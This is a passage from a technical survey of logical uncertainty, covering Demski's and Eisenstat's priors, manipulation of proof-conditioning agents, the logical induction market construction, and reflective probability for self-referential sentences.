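All of these priors eventually give every theorem of PA probability 1. In 2004 Gaifman suggested defining a limited reasoner's probabilities only on a finite set of sentences and requiring consistency only along chains of deduction that stay inside the set. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* uses a similar rule for a mathematician who can keep only a set S of sentences in mind. Two sentences must have the same probability only if some proof of their equivalence uses no sentences outside S. The mathematician can then be certain of the axioms of PA and still consider all ten values possible for a distant digit of π, provided that every proof of the right value uses a sentence outside S.

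Paul Christiano developed this approach in *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* (2014). According to MIRI's abstract, the paper offers a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to first-order sentences and updating them on observations. The main technical problem is relaxing logical consistency for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences. Christiano also treats a mathematical theory as hidden structure that constrains what we observe in the physical world, so ordinary observations can be evidence about abstract mathematical facts. On this view, the number on a calculator's screen is evidence about a product, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about a temperature.

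### From "90% of cases" to a single case

Let Q be a predicate that appears in no axiom, and suppose the agent learns that Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100. If the agent knows nothing else about some number n in this range, it should assign Q(n) a probability of about 0.9. At MIRI's workshop in December 2013, Christiano pointed out that Demski's prior instead gives about 0.5 if n has a short description.

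Hahn explains why. Once the theory contains the 90% statement, the process is as likely to draw Q(n) as its negation, so it effectively tosses a fair coin for each number it reaches. The statement allows 10^99 exceptions. About half the tosses make Q false, so the exceptions run out after about 2 × 10^99 numbers, and the process must then make Q true of the remaining 8 × 10^99. The overall proportion is correct, but short sentences tend to come up first, so the coin tosses go to numbers with short descriptions. These include 7, but also the hundred-digit number formed by the last hundred digits of 7^7^7^7 × π, rounded down. The agent therefore expects the exceptions to cluster among numbers that are easy to describe.

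This is the correct result of conditioning, because the 90% statement is itself a sentence that the process can draw. Fair coins alone would almost never make 90% of the instances true, so in nearly all the theories where the statement is true, the process drew it, or something that implies it, before settling most of the instances. If the language contained only the instances of Q, every pattern of truth values would be equally likely, and discarding the patterns that violate the statistic would leave each instance with probability 0.9.

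The same bias appears with three sentences a, b and c. Let q be "exactly one of a, b and c is true", and suppose that the process settles a, then q, then b and c. When the process reaches q, q can be true or false whatever the value of a, so a has probability 1/2 given q, and b and c have 1/4 each. An unbiased agent would give each sentence probability 1/3.

Demski doubted that this was a serious fault, because other short theories imply the statistic, such as "Q holds exactly when n is not divisible by 10", and they could be far more probable than a theory that requires 10^99 coin tosses. His point is fair for patterns that follow a simple rule. If the truth values have no such rule, a theory could still make Q(n) true exactly when F(n) or G(n) is, where F and G behave like fair coins. This gives 0.75, and more elaborate versions come closer to 0.9. Demski conceded that the prior might still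 leave the easily described cases nearer to 1/2.

Workshop participants distinguished generalization, the step from observed cases to a rule or a frequency, from specialization, the step from a frequency to a particular case. They thought that Demski's prior could generalize but had trouble specializing. Specialization is hard because the same sentence may belong to several sequences with different frequencies, and the agent has to decide which frequency to use.

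None of the repairs they discussed was complete. Drawing the sentences of a finite set with equal probability would remove the bias, but also the preference for simple theories. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent probabilities that maximise a quantity like entropy, with more weight on short sentences. Hahn thought it more promising to replace the statistic with "a random Q(n), drawn according to μ, is true with probability 90%", which would cover the short cases explicitly, though the language would then need symbols for μ. Another idea was to draw groups of sentences in compressed form. A long list of truth values that are 90% true can be compressed to less than half its length, so this process might find the frequency by itself.

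Researchers later worked on the two abilities separately. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes one as recognising logical relations, such as "A implies B", and the other as recognising how often similar claims are true when the agent can't work out whether a particular claim is. Logical induction combines both abilities.

### Misleading an agent with true proofs

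A perfect version of Demski's prior would learn nothing from a proof, since it already gives every theorem probability 1. An agent with computable probabilities can learn from proofs, and the natural way is to condition on each theorem when somebody proves it. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that someone who chooses which proofs such an agent sees can push its probability for a sentence X as low or as high as they like, without showing it anything false.

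Garrabrant found the simplest proof. Suppose a program computes the agent's probabilities exactly, these probabilities obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and no theorem has probability 0. Let X have a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

1. *Find a theorem that the agent doubts, given X.* Write a program E that computes the agent's probability for "E outputs 1", given X. E outputs 0 if this is above 1/2 and outputs 1 otherwise. E halts, so PA proves what it outputs. If it outputs 1, then "E outputs 1" is a theorem with probability at most 1/2, given X. If it outputs 0, the negation of that sentence is a theorem with probability below 1/2, given X. Call the theorem θ.
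2. *Show the agent a proof of "X implies θ".* This is a theorem because θ is. If X is false, the implication is true automatically, so its probability given not-X is 1. Given X, it is just the probability of θ, which is at most 1/2.
3. *Let the agent condition.* By Bayes' theorem, the odds of X are multiplied by a number no greater than 1/2.

The agent's new probabilities satisfy the same assumptions, so the manipulator can find a new θ and lower the probability of X again. If X starts at probability 1/2, the first three proofs lower it to at most 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9, and the tenth lowers it to at most 1/1025. To raise the probability of X, the manipulator does the same to not-X. If X is undecidable, the manipulator can alternate between lowering and raising its probability forever, so that the probability never converges. If PA will eventually prove X, the agent can still be almost certain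 that X is false until the proof arrives.

Each update is reasonable on its own. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* compares it to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem by which one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. The proof uses the axiom of choice, so the paradox may lower one's confidence in that axiom. The harm comes from selecting only consequences that shift one's confidence in the same direction.

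Demski had hoped that conditioning on "θ is provable" instead of on θ would protect the agent, but a slightly more complicated argument shows that its probabilities for many sentences can still be manipulated. He worried less about a hostile teacher than about the agent misleading itself by searching for proofs in an unlucky order. Someone at MIRI suggested that the agent was ignoring how its evidence had been selected. If a friend hands you ten red balls from a pit, your conclusions about the pit should depend on whether she picked them blindly or looked for red ones.

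### Conditioning on which sentence was shown

In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a prior that uses this idea, and *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents it. The process is the same as Demski's, except that a new sentence needs only to be propositionally consistent with the earlier ones, which a program can check with truth tables. The check treats a sentence that begins with "for every x" as a single unit. The new idea is to treat the random sequence as a model of what the agent will be shown, in order. When the agent sees a proof of φ at step n, it conditions on "the nth sentence in the sequence is φ", which is more information than φ alone. Its new probability for X is the probability that X appears in a sequence that begins with the sentences shown so far and continues by the same random process.

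If the agent has not yet settled X, the next draw is X with probability at least μ(X), and not-X with probability at least μ(not-X). Whatever it has seen,

μ(X) ≤ P(X) ≤ 1 − μ(not-X).

Suppose that μ gives X and its negation 0.001 each. The ten proofs from the earlier example would have pushed the probability of X below 0.001, but here it always stays between 0.001 and 0.999. A manipulator can still show the agent "X implies θ₁", "X implies θ₂" and so on. Each implication adds a way for the process to reject X. For example, drawing not-θ₁ now settles X as false. But however many implications the manipulator shows, X still has a 0.001 chance of being drawn first, so its probability can't fall below that.

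The same fact makes the prior computable to any accuracy within a known time. With the weights of 0.001, each draw settles X with probability at least 0.002, so the chance that X is still open after 5,000 draws is below 0.00005. Listing the possible sequences up to that length then gives the answer to within this margin. (The list would be absurdly long, so the method is of theoretical interest only.)

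The probability that Eisenstat's agent assigns to each sentence also converges, even if nobody ever proves or refutes the sentence. Nearly all the weight of μ lies on some finite set of sentences. These have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so the proofs shown to the agent eventually stop ruling out combinations. From then on, the probability of any given sentence hardly changes. The limit depends on which sentences the agent eventually sees, but not on their order. If the agent eventually sees every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent with PA.

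### What Eisenstat's prior leaves out

The bounds on manipulation are loose. With μ(φ) near 2^−ℓ, the lower bound for a 100-bit sentence is about 10^−30, so a determined manipulator could still make the agent bet heavily against a truth. The prior also doesn't help with specialization. Short instances of Q still tend to come up early, and the agent doesn't recognise that the 90% statement is related to them until somebody shows it the connection.

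Appel, in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), raises two more problems. An agent that insists on propositional consistency can't be uncertain about a propositional formula that would take centuries to check, though real reasoners are. It also can't learn to trust a reliable source. If a powerful computer has printed a thousand sentences and the agent has verified them all, the agent ought to believe the next one before checking it. The version of Demski's prior that draws programs can learn this, because it gives positive probability to an infinite list of sentences. But an agent with such a prior can't know how long a program it has given some weight will take to print X or not-X, so it loses the guarantee of an answer within a known time.

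Appel tries to recover trust by sampling programs that act as referees. A referee reads the sequence so far and accepts or rejects a proposed next sentence within a fixed time. One referee could enforce propositional consistency. Another could enforce trust in a computer by rejecting any sequence that contains both "the computer printed φ" and "not φ". When the referees disagree about whether φ or not-φ should come next, the process chooses at random, in proportion to the weight of the referees on each side, and drops those on the losing side. If the agent conditions on true theorems, this removes each inaccurate referee at its first mistake, so the accurate ones should come to dominate.

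Appel offers this as a sketch and admits it has gaps. Some sensible referees can end up rejecting both φ and not-φ, which disqualifies them. As a result, the agent expects rules that have always held to fail one day. The method also assumes that either φ or not-φ will turn up reasonably soon, which doesn't suit an agent that expects to see neither. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* still regarded logical induction as the gold standard because it too resists this kind of manipulation, though its probabilities don't come from conditioning a fixed prior.

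## How does logical induction treat general statements in finite time?

A logical inductor's probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, not the result of conditioning a fixed prior on proofs. Traders in this market buy and sell the $1 tickets of the Dutch book argument, now called shares. The only requirement is that no fast trading program can make unlimited money at these prices while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices and derived all the other properties of logical inductors from this requirement.

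### The market and its traders

The definition has four parts:

1. A *deductive process* is a program that outputs a finite set of sentences Dₙ on each day n and never withdraws any. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
2. A *market* is a program that gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n.
3. A *trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. Its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n.
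4. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains have none.

An assignment of truth values is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Under such an assignment, a trader's net worth is its cash plus $1 for every share it owns in a true sentence, minus $1 for every such share it has sold. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the same criterion and presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

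Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and the sentence enters the deductive process on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By day 9 it has spent $4.50 and could lose all of it. From day 10 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible assignment, so the trader has gained 50 cents for each day of trading, or $500 after 1,000 days. It never risked more than $4.50, so it exploits the market.

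A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never decides. If it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 under every plausible assignment, even if nobody learns which sentence is true.

The same kind of reasoning shows that prices converge. If the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never owning more than one share. So the price of φ must converge, whatever order the theorems come in. If an agent instead conditions on each new theorem, a manipulator can push its probabilities up and down forever.

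### How the market links a law to its instances

The rules for "and", "or" and "not" do not cover quantifiers, so a logical inductor treats the law L, "for every x, φ(x)", as a single unit with no internal structure. (More precisely, L is the negation of the unit "there is an x such that not φ(x)".) An assignment of truth values can therefore make L true and φ(7) false and still be plausible, until the deductive process outputs the theorem "L implies φ(7)".

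Suppose L costs 60 cents and φ(7) costs 40. A trader sells a share of L, buys a share of φ(7), and keeps the 20-cent difference. At first it could lose 80 cents, because if L were true and φ(7) false, it would owe $1 and receive nothing. Once "L implies φ(7)" appears, that combination is no longer plausible, and the trader gains at least 20 cents in every case. If the prices never changed, it could repeat the trade every day. In the limit, L therefore can't cost more than φ(7). Similar trades establish the other rules of coherence, so the limiting prices are coherent with PA.

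The deductive process may never provide the opposite implication, from the instances to the law. If L is true but PA can't prove it, no finite set of instances implies L in PA, and an implication from all the instances would be infinitely long. An assignment in which every instance is true and L is false therefore stays plausible forever, and it corresponds to a nonstandard model of PA.

### How to compute the prices

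Garrabrant and colleagues build the prices in three stages. They begin with a market that faces only one trader.

*Setting prices against one trader.* We start with any list of prices for the sentences that the trader might trade today. We adjust each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell. If the result is below 0, we replace it with 0, and if it is above 1, we replace it with 1. If the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit, whichever sentences are true.

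For example, suppose a trader buys 0.7 − p shares at price p, and sells when this number is negative. It makes no trade at 70 cents, so the market sets that price. If another trader buys one share at any price, the market charges it $1, which is the most the share can ever be worth.

The theorem fails for a trader that buys a share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, because no price would satisfy the condition. The definition therefore requires a trader's orders to change gradually as the price changes. For example, a permitted trader could reduce its purchases steadily from one share at 49 cents to none at 50 cents. This restriction also matters for sentences about the inductor's own prices.

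A program can't generally find the exact fixed point, but it can search through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader's order on day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under any assignment. The trader's total gain then stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

Some traders would otherwise run up unlimited debts, so the program gives a trader a budget of b dollars and reduces its orders so that it can't lose more than b under any plausible assignment. Suppose a trader with a $2 budget could already have lost $1.50 under one plausible assignment, and today's order could lose another $2 under the same assignment. Only 50 cents of the budget remains, so the program carries out at most a quarter of the order. The program doesn't reduce the orders of a trader whose possible losses stay within its budget.

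The final step combines every polynomial-time trader into one large trader. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the construction lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for only as many steps as its paired polynomial allows, and places no order if the program hasn't produced a valid one by then. The kth trader joins the pool on day k. Each trader takes part with every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, because nobody knows in advance how large a budget it will need. The pool multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b).

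With these weights, the pool can lose at most $2. If one trader made unlimited gains within some budget, the pool would too, since the other traders could reduce its gains by at most $2. But the market sets prices that keep the pool's total gain below $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

The argument also limits what each trader can gain. Trader 3, with a budget of $4, has weight 1/128 in the pool. If it gained $384, it would contribute $3 to the pool's profit, leaving at least $1 after the other traders' losses. Its gain must therefore stay below $384.

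Logic affects prices only through the traders and their budgets, because the procedure that sets prices does not use the theorems. When the deductive process outputs φ, traders that keep buying φ can no longer lose money on it, while those that keep selling it will use up their budgets. The remaining orders push the price of φ towards $1.

### Confidence in instances before their proofs arrive

Suppose a slow program, prg, outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove that it always does. PA can still prove "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" for any given n by working through the computation. If the running time grows quickly, the proof for the tenth input might take 10 days, the eleventh 100 days, and so on. An agent that waits for proofs would fall further behind with each input.

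A logical inductor doesn't have to wait for a proof of each statement. Its price on day n for "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" tends to $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result provability induction, and it holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, no matter how long their proofs are.

To prove it for a threshold of 90 cents, consider a trader that buys one share when the day's sentence costs less than this, waits for the proof, collects the dollar, and then looks for the next bargain. It has at most 90 cents at risk and gains at least 10 cents each time. If there were infinitely many bargains, it would exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

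Pricing the nth sentence by day n is only a convention. The sequence of sentences 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is also easy to write down, so the inductor learns to give sentence n² a high price by day n too.

Provability induction also applies to the instances of a true Π2 statement. If the twin prime conjecture is true, then for every n there is a pair of twin primes above Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function is computable but grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. PA can prove each such claim by verifying one suitable pair, so the price of the nth claim on day n tends to $1. The inductor can be confident that a pair exists that is too large for anyone to write down, even if it remains uncertain about the conjecture itself.

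An inductor also learns relations between sentences it can't yet settle. Suppose there is a series of groups of seven sentences. Exactly three sentences in each group are true, and PA can prove this for each group, but it is hard to find out which three. The inductor will learn to give the seven sentences in a group prices that add up to about $3. As the deductive process reveals more about one sentence, the inductor may change its price, and will then adjust the others.

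### Why an unrefuted law keeps a positive price

Logical inductors are non-dogmatic in the limit, meaning that if PA does not refute a law L, the price of L can't tend to 0. To prove this, suppose the price did tend to 0, and let a trader buy one share of L each time the price first falls below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Price has fallen below | Shares of L | Total spent, at most | Gain if L is true, at least |
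|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 1/4 | 2 | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| 1/8 | 3 | $0.875 | $2.125 |
| 1/1024 | 10 | $0.999 | $9.001 |
| 2^−100 | 100 | $1 | $99 |

The trader never spends more than $1 in total. PA does not refute L, so an assignment in which L is true is plausible every day, and under it each share is worth $1. If the price tended to 0, the trader would buy more and more shares and its possible gain would have no limit. The price must therefore stop falling at some positive value. A trader that sells shares as the price approaches $1 shows in the same way that a law PA doesn't prove can't reach a price of $1. (The full proof replaces these sudden purchases with gradual ones.)

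The trader may never collect any of this money, because PA may never decide L. The criterion still counts a gain that remains possible forever. Without this rule, the inductor could assign any price to an undecided sentence, and it might be unable to recover if the sentence later turned out to be a sensible new axiom. This is a reason to keep the rule, even though one could object that no real bookmaker would worry about a debt that nobody can ever claim.

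Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if the shortest program that prints an unrefuted sentence is k bits long, the sentence's limiting price is at least C · 2⁻ᵏ, where C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. Simpler laws therefore have a higher guaranteed minimum price. The bound resembles the one in Eisenstat's prior, but it holds only in the limit, and C may be tiny.

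A separate theorem covers theories with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If an agent gave each axiom an independent probability of 1/2, it would give the first 20 together a probability of less than one in a million, and the whole theory a probability of 0. A logical inductor gives all the axioms together a positive probability if a program can list them and they are consistent with what the inductor already accepts. It can therefore condition on the whole theory, and the resulting prices form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory.

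A logical inductor can still have extreme prices on particular days. If someone changed all its prices to 0 on day 23, the result would still satisfy the definition, because no trader can make unlimited gains from one bad day. Non-dogmatism guarantees only that such mistakes don't last forever.

### Consistency up to a bound and consistency in general

A logical inductor treats the general statement Con(PA), which says that PA is consistent, differently from its finite parts. These parts are sentences of the form "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) symbols or fewer", where f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, it can prove each of these sentences by checking all the proofs up to that length. The nth sentence takes little time to write down, even when f(n) is Ack(n, n) and the check would be physically impossible. By provability induction, the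 price of the nth sentence on day n therefore tends to $1 as n grows.

The probability that a logical inductor assigns to Con(PA) itself converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it. The inductor can therefore be nearly certain that nobody will find a contradiction within any length of time we can specify, while remaining unsure whether PA is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to a philosopher who answers practical questions about proofs confidently but brings up nonstandard numbers when asked about consistency in general.

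An inductor based on PA learns to trust the stronger theory ZFC in the same way, if ZFC is consistent. These results are unimpressive by themselves, since an agent could get them by assuming that every theory is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction. But that agent would also trust an inconsistent theory until the contradiction was found. If a program can quickly list a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to distrust the nth theory by day n, however long it would take to find a contradiction in it.

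The same contrast applies to programs that never stop. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA can't prove it, a program that searches for a counterexample will run forever. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to "the search stops within f(n) steps" tends to 0, but the probability it assigns to "the search stops" does not.

### Why Gaifman's condition fails

If PA is consistent, Gaifman's condition would require the price of Con(PA) to tend to $1. The trader from the table prevents this by buying shares in the negation of Con(PA) whenever they become cheap enough. The same rule keeps the price of any undecided sentence from tending to $0, whether the sentence is true or false.

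Suppose the price of Con(PA) settles at 90 cents and a trader buys a share every day. If Con(PA) is true, the trader gains 10 cents on each share. But an assignment in which Con(PA) is false stays plausible forever, and under that assignment the trader loses another 90 cents every day. Its possible losses have no limit, so the criterion doesn't count its strategy as exploitation.

Changing the criterion to count only assignments that are true of the ordinary natural numbers would force the price of every true universal statement towards $1. The earlier argument about stable stages rules this out for computably approximable prices with coherent limits. A logical inductor keeps the limiting prices of some true universal statements below $1, but in return it never lets the price of a true Π2 statement tend to 0.

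### Learning frequencies

Some sequences mix true and false sentences in no pattern that a fast program can find. An example is the sequence whose nth sentence is "digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7". The sentences are easy to write down, but after the first few, nobody can compute the digits. If these digits are as hard to predict as they appear, the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents. Each sentence's price later moves to $0 or $1, once the deductive process has settled the digit.

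The theorem behind this result defines "hard to predict" precisely. A selection rule picks out infinitely many sentences from the sequence, runs in polynomial time, and may use the market's prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such rule, the proportion of selected sentences that are true tends to p. (The rules may also select sentences partially, with weights between 0 and 1.) For any such sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. Nobody has proved that the digits of π satisfy this condition, so the figure of 10% depends on a plausible assumption.

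The price can't stay too low. If it were 8 cents infinitely often, a trader that bought 1,000 shares on such days would spend $80 and receive about $100. The trader has to wait for earlier sentences to be settled before it takes on new risks, because otherwise its possible losses could grow without limit. If the price were 12 cents infinitely often, the trader could sell in the same way.

Garrabrant and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to state this requirement. One is the Benford test, named after Benford's law, under which numbers from many sources begin with a 1 about 30.1% of the time (exactly log₁₀ 2). The test uses a sequence of numbers in Donald Knuth's arrow notation, each with one more arrow than the last. The first two are 3↑3 = 27 and 3↑↑3 = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, and the third, 3↑↑↑3, is an exponential tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. An algorithm passes if its probability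 for "the nth number begins with a 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 when it has far too little time to compute the number. As with π, the test rests on the assumption that no fast program can predict the digits better.

The test was introduced with an algorithm that passes it by looking for a frequency that no simple, fast selection rule can improve on. This algorithm dealt only with frequencies and did not make the probabilities of logically related sentences consistent with each other. Under the same assumption about the digits, a logical inductor also arrives at 30.1%, and its prices become coherent too.

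Frequencies can be harder to learn when sentences come in groups that are true or false together. Suppose the first group has one sentence, each later group has ten times as many as the one before, and the parity of a distant digit of π decides whether the sentences in each group are true. If the first three groups are false and the fourth is true, 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the fifth group is then false, the proportion drops to 9%. The proportion may never converge, but a price of 50 cents still seems right for a sentence whose group has not yet been settled. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases by allowing only selection rules that select many more sentences after earlier ones have been settled, not before.

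Anyone comparing prices with results in this example would find the inductor badly calibrated for long periods, because it would have given 50% to thousands of sentences that were nearly all true or nearly all false. The theory gives a stronger guarantee where the proportion of true sentences converges. In the long run, 80% of the sentences that the inductor prices at about 80 cents are true.

The theorem about frequencies applies only to sentences that PA eventually decides, so it doesn't settle Christiano's example, in which 90% of the numbers up to 10^100 have a property Q that appears in no axiom. Even with the 90% statement added, PA wouldn't decide Q(n) for a particular n, so no trader could count on a bet on Q(n) paying out. Logical induction solves the problem of using a frequency to assign a probability to a single case when the cases will eventually be checked, which covers most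 questions about long computations.

### Running time and the limits of the guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It tries one list of prices after another until it finds one that works. To test each list, it has to consider every combination of truth values for the sentences in the day's order, and 40 sentences have about 10^12 combinations. The total running time also depends on the sequence in which the algorithm lists traders and prices, which the definition does not specify.

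Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that polynomial time is not essential to the criterion. One could allow only traders that need at most about n² steps on day n. The market would then be faster to compute but would miss patterns that only slower traders can find. They also concede that how their algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A price results from the combined orders of many traders, so it doesn't come with a reason that a mathematician could check.

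The guarantees also don't limit how long learning takes. The price of the nth theorem in an easy sequence is within 1 cent of $1 from some day onwards, but that day may be arbitrarily late. In the construction, a trader's possible gain stays below 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars, where k is its place in the list and b is its budget. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, this limit is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. The proof therefore allows the market to make very many mistakes before it has to learn a pattern this trader detects.

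Better engineering can't provide a general deadline. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence φ and any margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether PA proves φ by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, φ is a theorem.
2. For ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, look for a day after the deadline on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less. If one turns up, φ is not a theorem.

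If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. One of the searches therefore always stops with the right answer. But no program can decide which sentences PA proves, so no program can compute the deadline. Any logical inductor for PA, however efficient, has this limitation.

A bounded agent would also want to choose what to think about. If it must decide by tomorrow whether to rely on a conjecture, it should spend its time on facts that bear on that conjecture. The algorithm can't direct its computation this way. Each day it prices only the finitely many sentences that the pool might trade, and it gives every other sentence price 0, even easy theorems. The agent may wait a very long time for a useful price on the sentence it cares about, and it would still need a separate method for turning prices into decisions.

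## What probability should a statement about its own probability get?

Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She can't pretend, so she will get the promotion if and only if her own probability of getting it is below 1/2. Whether she is confident or doubtful, she therefore has reason to switch to the opposite view. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts the example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves to show that ordinary situations can have the structure of a logical paradox.

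The same structure appears in arithmetic if we add a symbol P for the agent's probabilities and some vocabulary for values that aren't fractions. By the diagonal lemma, PA proves some sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2". G is the probabilistic liar with threshold 1/2.

Suppose the agent's probabilities are coherent with PA, and the agent always knows which side of 1/2 each of them is on. There are two cases:

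- If P(G) is below 1/2, the agent is certain that it is. G is equivalent to that statement, so P(G) = 1.
- If P(G) is at least 1/2, the agent is certain of that too. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. The earlier argument about program D showed that no program can compute coherent probabilities, but this one doesn't depend on computation, so an agent with unlimited time would face the same problem. The agent must either know less about its own probabilities or relax the requirement of coherence. Philosophers disagree about whether incoherent credences can be rational.

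A third option is to ban sentences like G, for example by using a hierarchy of languages in which each level has a symbol only for the probabilities of sentences at lower levels. Campbell-Moore objects that such bans prevent us from expressing many ordinary claims, including general claims about all of an agent's beliefs and examples like Alice's.

### Almost exact self-knowledge

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a very slight weakening of self-knowledge. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ, including sentences that contain the symbol P, and to all fractions a and b:

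if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

An agent that gives φ probability 0.7 is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language can contain a probability function for its own sentences even though it can't contain its own truth predicate.

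The principle determines the probability of the liar. If P(G) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of this, and P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and P(G) would be 0. So P(G) must be exactly 1/2. The agent is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but gives only probability 1/2 to "P(G) < 1/2". With a threshold of 0.3, the liar gets probability 0.3, and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that its probability is very slightly below 0.3.

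The agent puts half of its probability on models in which the symbol P has a value for G just below 1/2. That value differs from 1/2 by less than 1/10, 1/100 and every other ordinary positive fraction, so these models must contain nonstandard numbers.

### Why such probabilities exist

The proof resembles the method that sets a logical inductor's prices, but uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem instead of Brouwer's. Brouwer's theorem applies to functions that give one output for each input, while Kakutani's allows a set of outputs.

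Suppose the agent accepts a value x for P(G), the probability of the liar sentence, to within any positive margin. If x is below 1/2, the agent must give G probability 1, and if x is above 1/2, it must give G probability 0. If x is exactly 1/2, the agent knows only that P(G) is extremely close to 1/2, so it may give G any probability from 0 to 1. The graph of permitted outputs is therefore a step with a vertical line at x = 1/2, and it includes the point where input and output are both 1/2. If the agent had exact self-knowledge, it could output only 0 for the input 1/2, so the graph would have a gap and no output would match its input.

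The full proof treats all sentences at once:

1. Let A be the set of all assignments that are coherent with PA, including its induction axioms for formulas that contain P. We can treat each assignment as a point in an infinite-dimensional cube with one coordinate per sentence. A is convex, because an average of two coherent assignments is coherent. It is also compact, since the cube is compact and a limit of coherent assignments is coherent.
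2. For each assignment P′ in A, list every statement "a < P(φ) < b" for which a < P′(φ) < b. Let F(P′) be the set of assignments in A that give all these statements probability 1.
3. F(P′) is never empty. To find a member, take the ordinary natural numbers, let the symbol P stand for P′, and put all the probability on this one model. F(P′) is also convex.
4. F has a closed graph. Suppose the inputs P′₁, P′₂, … converge to P′, the permitted outputs P₁, P₂, … converge to P*, and a < P′(φ) < b. From some point on, the inputs also give φ a value between a and b, so the outputs give "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1. Their limit P* therefore does too, and is a permitted output for P′.
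5. By Kakutani's theorem, some assignment is a permitted output for itself. It therefore satisfies the reflection principle.

Step 4 relies on the intervals being open. Suppose the inputs give φ the values 1/2 − 1/k for k = 3, 4, 5, …. These values all lie outside the closed interval from 1/2 to 1, but their limit, 1/2, lies in it. Under a principle for closed intervals, the outputs might all give probability 0 to "P(φ) is at least 1/2", while the limiting input would require probability 1. Such a principle would also include the case a = b, which is exact self-knowledge.

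Kakutani's theorem doesn't show how to find the assignment. A later post, *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, gives a proof by its author and Sam Eisenstat that some assignments satisfying the principle are computably approximable.

### The clash with Gaifman's condition

Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the agent would be certain of this and therefore of G, making P(G) equal to 1. So P(G) = 1, and the agent is certain of G even though G is false.

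Since the agent is certain that P(G) is below 1, it is also certain that the difference is at least 1/n for some positive whole number n:

P("there is an n such that P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n") = 1.

But P(G) is actually 1, so for any particular n, the reflection principle makes the agent certain that P(G) is above 1 − 1/n. Therefore

P("P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n") = 0 for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

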